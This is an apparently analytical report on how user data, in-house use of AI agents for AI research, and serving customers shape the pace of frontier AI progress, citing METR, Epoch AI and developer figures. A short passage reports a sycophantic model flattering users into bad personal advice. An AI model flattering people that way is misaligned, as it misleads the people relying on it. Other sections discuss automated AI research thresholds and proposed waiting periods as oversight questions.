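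A computer can check some tasks without human judgment, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a math answer with the known solution. Cursor used such tasks to train Grok 4.5, a model it built with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and groups of AI agents then built and tested a practice environment around it. Some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

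Many of the problems had to be hard enough that even the best models failed. This gives them an advantage over user data, because a model learns little from requests it already handles well, and these make up a growing share of user requests as models improve. Users who push a model to its limits remain valuable, but a developer can now produce thousands of difficult tasks without waiting for users to bring them.

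Checkable tasks are a poor substitute for real users when the user's behavior is the hard part to simulate. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes their mind and dislikes needless questions. Some models simulate users, but their mistakes carry over to the model they help train.

Developers can use synthetic data, which AI models generate, to get much more out of a small amount of human data. For example, Meta's reward model picked the best of several machine-written replies to a real message. Developers can also generate the messages with a model, or use distillation to copy some of what a competitor learned from its users. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares synthetic judgments with real ones in a system that recommends short videos. Training on users' actual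 reactions increased viewing time by 0.610 percent, and training on a reward model's predictions achieved most of that gain, at 0.537 percent.

### Better products and more capable models

Nearly all these measured gains were in products. Users kept more of Composer's edits, saw fewer unwanted suggestions and spent longer with Meta's characters. None of the experiments shows a comparable rise in general capability, and training for what users enjoy can reduce it. Version 7 of Meta's characters scored 50.5 percent on a test of difficult mathematics and 66.6 percent on a programming test, while the Llama model it started from scored 68.0 and 86.0 percent. Meta finished this version before the public launch, so the losses came from training it for sociable conversation, not from the public's data. Most of the user data Meta collected later also favored sociable conversation.

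Data from work differs because users are often trying to solve difficult problems. When a programmer corrects an agent's mistake, the record contains the code, the failed attempt and the repair. Grok 4.5 is the largest known attempt to build a general model with such records. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which show how developers work with code, tools and agents. That is far more data than the ratings used to adjust a finished model provide, and it resembles a new source of pretraining text.

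The results were good but did not put the company in the lead. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk described Grok 4.5 as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models, which had until recently been Anthropic's best. Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 on several tests in its developer's own chart, but it did not beat the largest and newest rival models. In August, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

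We can't tell from one model how much the Cursor data contributed, because SpaceXAI also used large amounts of compute, research papers and the agent-built tasks. Without the data, Grok 4.5 might have been considerably worse. Still, the case is evidence against the idea that access to users' work is enough to reach the frontier. SpaceX evidently valued Cursor highly, since it paid $60 billion for the company (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*), but that price also covered a popular product, its revenue and its staff.

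Cursor's earlier history suggests how user data and general capability can work together. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 by further training Kimi K2.5, another developer's open model, on code and in simulated programming environments. In Cursor's own editor, Composer 2.5 rivalled leading models but cost less, at about $0.44 a task in its fast mode compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. The general ability came largely from a developer without Cursor's users, and Cursor's knowledge of its product helped turn that ability into a good programming tool.

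Interaction data therefore seems to matter less than revenue or research compute for the pace of frontier progress. It may matter more in future if the remaining weaknesses are in long, loosely defined work, where results cannot be checked automatically and only the person who wanted the work can judge them.

### Learning by releasing

Users also reveal things that developers hadn't thought to measure. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A flattering answer does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing a restaurant. The discovery led OpenAI to take such faults more seriously, and it decided to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

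Misuse has also been hard to predict. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI wrote that it had worried most about people using its GPT-3 model for political disinformation. But the abuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

OpenAI uses experience with users to argue for gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued for releasing a series of increasingly capable models so that the company and society can learn from each one while the stakes are still fairly low. By this reasoning, a developer that keeps its models private until they are very powerful would face all the surprises at once, with less practice at handling them.

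Widespread use can reveal rare failures that testing would probably miss. If a serious failure occurs once in a million conversations, a team that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. A product with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 examples daily. Paid testers can search for failures they expect, but they would struggle to find as many examples of failures they don't expect.

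However, users can produce examples of a fault without noticing it. People in OpenAI's A/B test approved of the sycophantic model, while a few expert testers sensed the problem before release. In that case, listening to a few attentive people would have worked better than counting the reactions of many. The wide release confirmed the fault within two days, but by then ordinary users had received the bad advice. OpenAI later proposed a trial stage for volunteers who want to give direct feedback, which would provide some of the same lessons while exposing fewer people.

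Gradual release also depends more on having users than on charging them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, and it could have learned from the same failures without ever charging anyone.

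## Using models inside the company that builds them

Some of a developer's heaviest users are its own researchers, who can use a new model before its public release to help build its successor. The model writes experiment code, starts runs, debugs crashes and analyses the results. The team can then test more ideas each month, so the successor should arrive sooner. If the successor is better at research, it saves the team even more time on the following model. This in-house use, also called internal deployment, could continue without customers as long as someone paid for the chips.

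OpenAI announced in 2025 that it wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026. This system would carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached this goal by its own measurements. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

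### Which steps models have taken over

Models have taken over more of the coding at AI companies than of any other work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Claude also diagnoses faults. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting that caused the crashes, a job that would normally have taken two to three days.

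Models are also good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

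Anthropic gave Claude agents the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

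People still mostly choose what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion from one of those models, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

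OpenAI found a similar division of labor when it sorted its agents' output by type of research task. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of that output. Agents also needed supervision on longer jobs, with humans intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Other steps are limited by the supply of chips, so having an agent start a training run does not make it finish sooner. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown greatly since 2025, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

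### Heavy use and faster progress

By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

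Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that spending levelled off at roughly $160 a day in early summer, then rose sharply in late July. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending kept growing into the autumn, when Epoch AI found it doubling about every month.

Research did not speed up at nearly that rate. The value of model usage at list prices rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they give it the same work. Agents' working hours are also a poor measure of research speed, because a researcher can run several agents on one problem and discard most of what they produce.

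Agents also take on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, so the fixes did not save it four years of an engineer's time.

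Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8 percent of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built it differently.

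Counting lines of code has similar faults. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review of code has also become a bottleneck there, and Claude now reviews every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

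### Trials and surveys

A controlled trial can avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing which tasks developers may use AI for and comparing how long the tasks take with and without it. METR first ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that the trial found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks this is too low, because the programmers who expected AI to help them most were less willing to join a trial that required them to do some tasks without it. Recruiting a fair comparison group gets harder as people come to depend on agents. The trial also doesn't measure how much a frontier developer's staff gain from newer models that outsiders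 do not have.

Surveys of those staff give much larger numbers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic survey, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

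Part of the disagreement is about what "4 times" means. Under the strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do all their work, including meetings and whiteboard sessions, four times as fast. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely. Alongside the survey, the AI Futures Project cites Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 times for AI research labor.

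### A limit on the speed-up

Someone who writes code ten times faster does not finish a research project ten times sooner. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *k* and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and agents do 60 percent of the work (*p* = 0.6) ten times faster (*k* = 10). Those 60 hours shrink to 6 and the other 40 are unchanged, so the project takes 46 hours, a speed-up of about 2.2. If the agents did their share instantly, the speed-up would still be only 2.5. If they instead did 90 percent of the work at the original tenfold speed, it would be 5.3.

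Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It assumes that the work stays the same, which is not quite true of research. A team that can produce code quickly can replace one carefully planned experiment with twenty rough ones. It may then gain more than the formula allows, or less if it has to spend extra hours reading what the agents wrote or waiting for enough chips to run all twenty experiments.

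### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough attempt to measure the effect on progress itself. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

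METR fitted trends to Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, at which models are strongest.

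METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. This estimate excludes the pick-up in late 2025 because METR thinks other factors contributed to it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR quotes its explanation that this was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

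In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings to estimate for the AI Futures Project that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributing 80 percent of the 0.9 increase to AI gives a speed-up of 1.72. The result depends heavily on both inputs. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli argues, the speed-up is less than 1.45. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI's share is 80 percent, the speed-up is 1.32.

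Even the lower figures would be considerable for a loop that barely existed two years earlier. In August, the group's most aggressive model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if AI doubles the overall pace of progress by improving methods alone, methods must improve more than twice as fast. Their pace must triple if they normally supply half of progress, or rise 2.5-fold if they supply two-thirds.

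If labor and compute for experiments contribute equally to better methods, labor must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, so Cotra's rounded range of 2 to 3 for the speed-up implies 4 to 9 times as much labor. Cotra arrives at roughly 10 after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

By the formula above, a tenfold gain in labor would require AI to speed up more than 90 percent of researchers' work, however fast it was at its share. Anthropic suggests that setting direction may be less than a tenth of the work, which would make such a gain possible. OpenAI's record of interventions on long tasks is evidence of a larger human share, at least up to July. If the gain in labor is well below tenfold, then either progress has not doubled or something besides AI research labor, such as more compute for experiments, contributed more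 than METR thinks.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the coming year. That could change as agents improve, because the steps they can't do will take up more of each project and experiments will compete for the same chips.

### "Closing the loop" in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic uses "closing the loop" for a stage at which agents could build and train models themselves, so that Claude would continuously improve later versions of itself. In June 2026 the company wrote that it had not reached this stage and that reaching it was not inevitable. By October it was telling prospective shareholders about this stage. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that closing the loop is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

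Each model sells for only a short time. A competitor whose models did most of the work on their successors could release new ones more often and draw Anthropic's customers away. Using its own models in-house therefore helps Anthropic defend its sales as well as do research.

A prospectus has to both warn investors about risks and interest them in the shares, and a claim that the product improves itself does both. Outside evidence suggests that the claim is more than salesmanship. According to Cotra, the prospectus states that Anthropic "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold has two conditions: progress runs at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated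 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### How far the loop depends on sales

Running the agents costs a frontier developer relatively little. If a thousand researchers each used $7,000 of output every working day, the yearly bill at list prices would be $1.75 billion, about a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research in the first quarter of 2026. The experiments those agents start cost much more, and customers or investors pay for the chips.

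Customers also help pay for the agents' development, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell the same tools their own researchers use, Claude Code and Codex. Programmers will pay so much for a good coding agent that the companies have had a commercial reason to concentrate on coding, the skill that most helps their own research. Outside programmers also try the agents on far more kinds of software than any one company owns, and report what breaks.

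A laboratory without customers, including one in a state program, would still have good reason to build an AI agent for its own use. Its researchers could report faults directly to the people who train the model. The agent might even be more useful to them, since it wouldn't have to suit thousands of different companies. Selling the agent would bring in revenue and expose it to a wider range of uses.

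Staff can use new models before customers do, which also suggests that the loop can run without sales. Anthropic's charts list Mythos Preview twice, first for the period when only staff had access and then as a released model. If Willison is right about Astra, OpenAI's researchers nearly quadrupled their spending on agents while using a model that customers could not yet buy.

### Amodei's proposed waiting period

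Developers use new models in-house before or while selling them, so a law could slow either in-house use or sales without stopping the other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The rule would restrict in-house use, but the developer could keep selling the new model during the wait and use the revenue for research afterwards.

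The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers would still have their older models. Suppose those models let a team work at 1.4 times its unaided speed, and the new one would raise that to 1.7. During a 75-day wait, the team would do 105 days' worth of unaided work instead of the 127.5 it could have done with the new model. It would then need about 13 days with the new model to catch up. If the new model raised its speed to 3 times the unaided rate, catching up would take 40 days. The same rule would therefore delay developers more as their models became better at research.

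Developers would also find other uses for their chips. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but about 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. Although the restrictions covered training Astra rather than using it as a research assistant, a team waiting for a new assistant could shift its effort in the same way.

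Selling the model during the wait would create a loophole if rival developers could buy access and use it for their own research. To close it, the rule would have to cover every frontier developer's research, no matter who built the model. Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone in any case. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants the other measures to apply across the industry.

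## What serving customers costs in speed

Selling a model takes chips, staff and management time that a developer could use to build the next one. Chip use is the easiest of these to measure, because press reports and company filings show roughly how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing bills between customers and research.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute

OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2024 was $6.8 billion, according to the press reports used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that about $5 billion of that went to research. The rest, about 26 percent, went mostly to serving customers. In 2025 the bill rose to $16.3 billion, and reported figures suggest that OpenAI split it roughly evenly between research and serving.

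OpenAI's spending on serving customers therefore more than quadrupled in a year, while its spending on research compute rose by about 60 percent. If OpenAI had kept its 2024 split, research would have received $12 billion in 2025 instead of about $8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled over the year, so the part available for research still grew by a factor of about 2.7 despite its smaller share.

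These figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. That fleet may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's, but OpenAI probably could not have moved those chips to research, because Microsoft controls them.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute split using figures that The Information published late that year. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion at a gross margin of 40 percent, so serving customers cost the other 60 percent, or $2.7 billion. Research and training took $4.1 billion of compute. Serving customers therefore accounted for about 40 percent of the total.

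The share of compute spending that goes to serving customers seems to have fallen in 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to serving customers. The margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* is consistent with that estimate. If 85 percent is the margin on serving alone, serving cost 15 percent of the half-year's $16.3 billion revenue, or about $2.4 billion, which is 27 percent of the compute bill.

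That calculation is sensitive to the margin. Customers' share of compute would be a third at a margin of 82 percent and more than half at 70 percent. The apparent fall since 2025 may also be partly due to different definitions, if the older 40 percent margin included costs that the newer figure leaves out. Still, Anthropic's revenue in those six months was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, and nothing suggests that customers took a correspondingly larger share of its chips. A developer can sell much more without giving up much more of its research compute if it earns more from each chip.

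Small developers may use very little compute to serve customers, so they would free up little by stopping. Z.ai, a Chinese company, spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025 and $9 million on serving, or about 5 percent of the total.

### Research compute is mostly experiments

Final training runs use a small part of research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that these runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

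Denain and Wu estimated what the runs cost from the number of operations each one took:

*cost* = *F* × *p* / (3600 × *v* × *u*)

*F* is the number of operations, *v* is the chip's top speed in operations per second, *u* is the fraction of that speed the run achieves and *p* is the hourly price of a chip. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $22 million on chips that have a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 25 percent of that speed and rent for $2 an hour. Each company's spending over a year was then matched with the models it released one quarter later, since the research for a model comes months before its release.

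The results are rough. Denain and Wu allowed for pretraining to use 15 to 35 percent of a chip's top speed and for prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, which together change the cost of a run almost fivefold. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its video models, and drops to about 12 percent without them. Chips are idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. None of this is likely to raise a share of a tenth to more than half.

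In 2024, OpenAI spent more than three times as much on serving as on final training runs. If it had moved all its serving chips to those runs, it could have made them over four times as large. But it would more likely have used most of the chips to test methods, since most of its research compute already went to that.

### What a developer would gain by serving nobody

If a developer uses a share *s* of its compute for customers and moves all of it to research, its research compute grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Suppose its total compute was already growing by a factor of *G* each year. The move is then worth as much as

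*t* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *G*

years of growth. With a serving share of one half, research compute doubles. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles in six months, so the developer gains six months. With a share of one third, research compute rises by half, which is worth about 3.5 months.

| Serving share | Research compute multiplied by | Months gained, compute growing 4× a year | Growing 3× | Growing 2.5× |
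|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.37 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 33% | 1.50 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.1 |

Fourfold growth matches how fast OpenAI's compute grew in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected about the same for 2026. The rate may not last, because the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If compute grows more slowly, the same saving is worth more months.

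A developer can gain from moving its serving chips to research only once, because it then has none left to move. A rival that keeps half its chips on customers and quadruples its compute every year will have the same research compute six months later. If the developer without customers then grows more slowly, it loses its lead. If its compute triples each year while the rival's quadruples, the lead lasts 2.4 years against a rival that uses half its chips to serve customers, and 1.4 years against one that uses a third.

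More research compute also takes time to produce better models. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress depends on labor and research compute, and doubling the compute with the same staff makes progress 1.37 times as fast. The rival's research speeds up too as it adds chips. If both keep their staff constant and their compute quadruples each year, the developer that stopped serving is about three months ahead after one year and about five months ahead after three, and its lead never exceeds six months.

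These calculations assume that every chip is equally useful for research, although some hardware is better suited to serving. They also assume that the developer can reassign the chips, but roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude on services that cloud companies sold, and Anthropic may have had little control over that compute. Most importantly, they assume that compute would keep growing at the same rate without revenue from customers.

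### Staff, sales and support

A developer with customers has to employ people to build apps, answer complaints, negotiate contracts and keep the service running. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion, or 30 percent of its expenses, on things other than compute, mostly staff. Published figures do not separate researchers from people who work on products.

Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, more than its serving costs, which an 85 percent margin would put at roughly $2.4 billion. The $3.17 billion would have bought about a third more compute. But part of it went to Amazon, Google and Microsoft as their cut of Claude sales, and without those sales Anthropic would not have had that part to spend on chips.

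Salaries are small compared with revenue at these companies. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that revenue per employee was about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. Hiring a thousand more product staff at $1 million each would have cost Anthropic about 1.5 percent of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Products slow research more when they occupy people who could otherwise do it. Many sales and support staff could not switch to designing training methods, but an engineer who makes a chat service reliable could often do the same for a training cluster. Neither company publishes the share of its potential researchers who work on products, but suppose, for illustration, that it is a fifth. Moving them to research would make the research staff 25 percent larger and, on Greenblatt's formula, speed up software progress by 13 percent. Doubling research compute as well would make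 progress about 1.5 times as fast.

### When there are too few chips for everyone

Developers can protect research by limiting how much customers can use their models. In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowance faster at busy times, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had said several weeks earlier that the company lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Customers also experienced outages.

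Yet on the estimates above, more than two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in those months went to something other than serving customers. The company could have relaxed its limits by taking chips from research, and it evidently did so only up to a point. Anthropic lost some goodwill and probably some sales because of the shortage, but there is little sign that the shortage slowed its research much.

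Competition limits how far a developer can restrict customers' use. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, Axios reported. Amodei had signaled that he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much compute. But by the third quarter, Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term capacity.

OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using its coding agent Codex each week rose to four million. Dropping a product frees chips, but OpenAI could have given them to its coding customers as easily as to its researchers.

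Customer demand varies over the day, which reduces the conflict between serving customers and doing research. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI compute, told Scientific American that customers' use spikes when people are awake, whereas training runs continuously. A developer needs enough chips for the busiest hour and can use many of them for research during the rest of the day. Anthropic already schedules training around peak hours, according to Axios' source.

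Suppose a company with 1,000 chips needs 600 for customers at peak demand but only 360 on average. If it reserves 600 all day, research gets 400, and closing the product would multiply research compute by 2.5. If it lets research use the reserved chips when they are idle, research gets 640 on average, and closing the product would multiply research compute by about 1.6. Small experiments and data generation can use these idle periods fairly easily. A large training run is harder to fit in because it needs thousands of connected chips for weeks.

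Developers also buy capacity for customers they do not have yet. A company that orders data centers two years ahead will sometimes have more chips than its customers need, and its researchers can use the surplus, at least until the company has to cut back to pay its bills.

### Making models cheap

Customers want good answers at a low price, so a commercial developer can't aim only for the most capable model. For a service that answers a billion requests a day, a model that costs 1 cent per request would cost $3.65 billion a year to run, and one that costs a fifth as much would save $2.9 billion. That saving would justify employing a large team to make a smaller model nearly as good. A laboratory whose only users are a few thousand researchers would save very little that way and could put the team to work on its best model instead.

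This pressure affects which models users get. ChatGPT has an automatic mode that chooses a model for each question, so a query about the weather does not go to an expensive one. Anthropic made the cheaper Claude Sonnet the default for users.

Some of the work that goes into lowering the cost of serving customers also helps research. Reinforcement learning, generating synthetic data and using in-house agents all involve running finished or half-finished models, so software that serves customers more cheaply can make these cheaper too.

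Epoch AI has found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Its Data Insights also report that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

If half of a developer's research compute goes to running models, running them 1.8 times as efficiently lets the same chips do about 28 percent more research. Giving up customers who use a third of the developer's chips would allow 50 percent more. So if serving customers led to the efficiency gain, the gain could make up for a good part of the research lost to serving them.

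Customers are only part of the reason inference gets cheaper. A laboratory that relied on reinforcement learning would want cheaper inference even without customers, and some of the improvement comes from chips that anyone can buy. Customers mainly add urgency, because a developer with a large serving bill sees the savings immediately. Some effort also goes to problems that researchers don't have, such as answering millions of people within a second or two.

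### Safeguards and the case of Mythos Preview

A model sold to the public needs protection against misuse. The developer has to test what the model could help criminals do, build filters, and watch for people who get around them. This takes staff and compute, and it can delay a release.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows how separate such a delay can be from research. In April 2026 the company restricted access to the model, citing a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. In a June review for Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. They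 were less sure that it was much better in practice at finding flaws.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general customers on 9 June. The model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic's own research teams were already using Mythos Preview in March, and the acceleration that METR measured at the company covers the months when the model was restricted. Holding the model back did not stop the company's research, but without a comparison, nobody can say whether an immediate release would have made that research slower or faster.

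The restriction didn't stop sales either. It lasted for most of the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made its first operating profit. Customers were buying its other models, and chips were so scarce that Anthropic might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone.

Anthropic withheld one model for about two months while its others kept earning money, and even the withheld model had some outside users through the Glasswing partners. The case is therefore limited evidence about a developer with no products. It is much better evidence that a developer can separate a model's release date from the date its researchers start using it.

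A restriction on the research itself, such as OpenAI's on Astra in August 2026, takes chips away from work on the model. A program without customers could skip the public filters, but it would still have to guard against theft of the model and harm from its own agents. Those precautions can interrupt research directly.

### Serving's share by 2030

The one-time gain will grow if customers take a larger share of compute, which seems likely for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that by 2030 inference will overtake training and use more than half of all AI compute.

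Frontier developers may not follow the industry trend. Inference includes running a company's own agents as well as serving its customers, and most of the world's AI chips belong to firms that don't train frontier models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projects that the leading developer will give a shrinking share of its compute to outside customers as it automates more of its research. Anthropic's apparent fall from 40 percent to under a third is consistent with that, although higher margins could explain it just as well.

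The two forecasts imply very different gains for a program that serves no customers. If the share of a frontier developer's compute used for serving rose to 60 percent, such a program would gain eight months if compute grew fourfold a year, or a full year if it grew only 2.5-fold. If the share fell to 10 percent, the gain at fourfold growth would be less than one month.

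## Developers that advanced with little or no revenue

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best-known attempt to build frontier AI without releasing a product first. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company announced "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The founders planned to sell nothing before then, so that product cycles and short-term commercial pressure wouldn't distract them. Investors put in $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation.

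In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that $3 billion went further than it seemed. Rivals had raised much more, he said, but they had set aside a lot of their compute for serving customers, needed a large staff of engineers and salespeople, and had some of their researchers working on product features. He argued that the difference in what was left for research was therefore "a lot smaller".

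OpenAI's figures for 2025 partly support this. If SSI had spent its entire $3 billion on compute over two years, OpenAI's cloud computing bill of $16.3 billion would have been 11 times SSI's yearly spending, but the half that went to research would have been only about 5 times as much. Patel similarly objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger developers divide their compute among many projects and types of model. If OpenAI had split its research compute evenly between five projects, each would have received about as much as SSI could afford.

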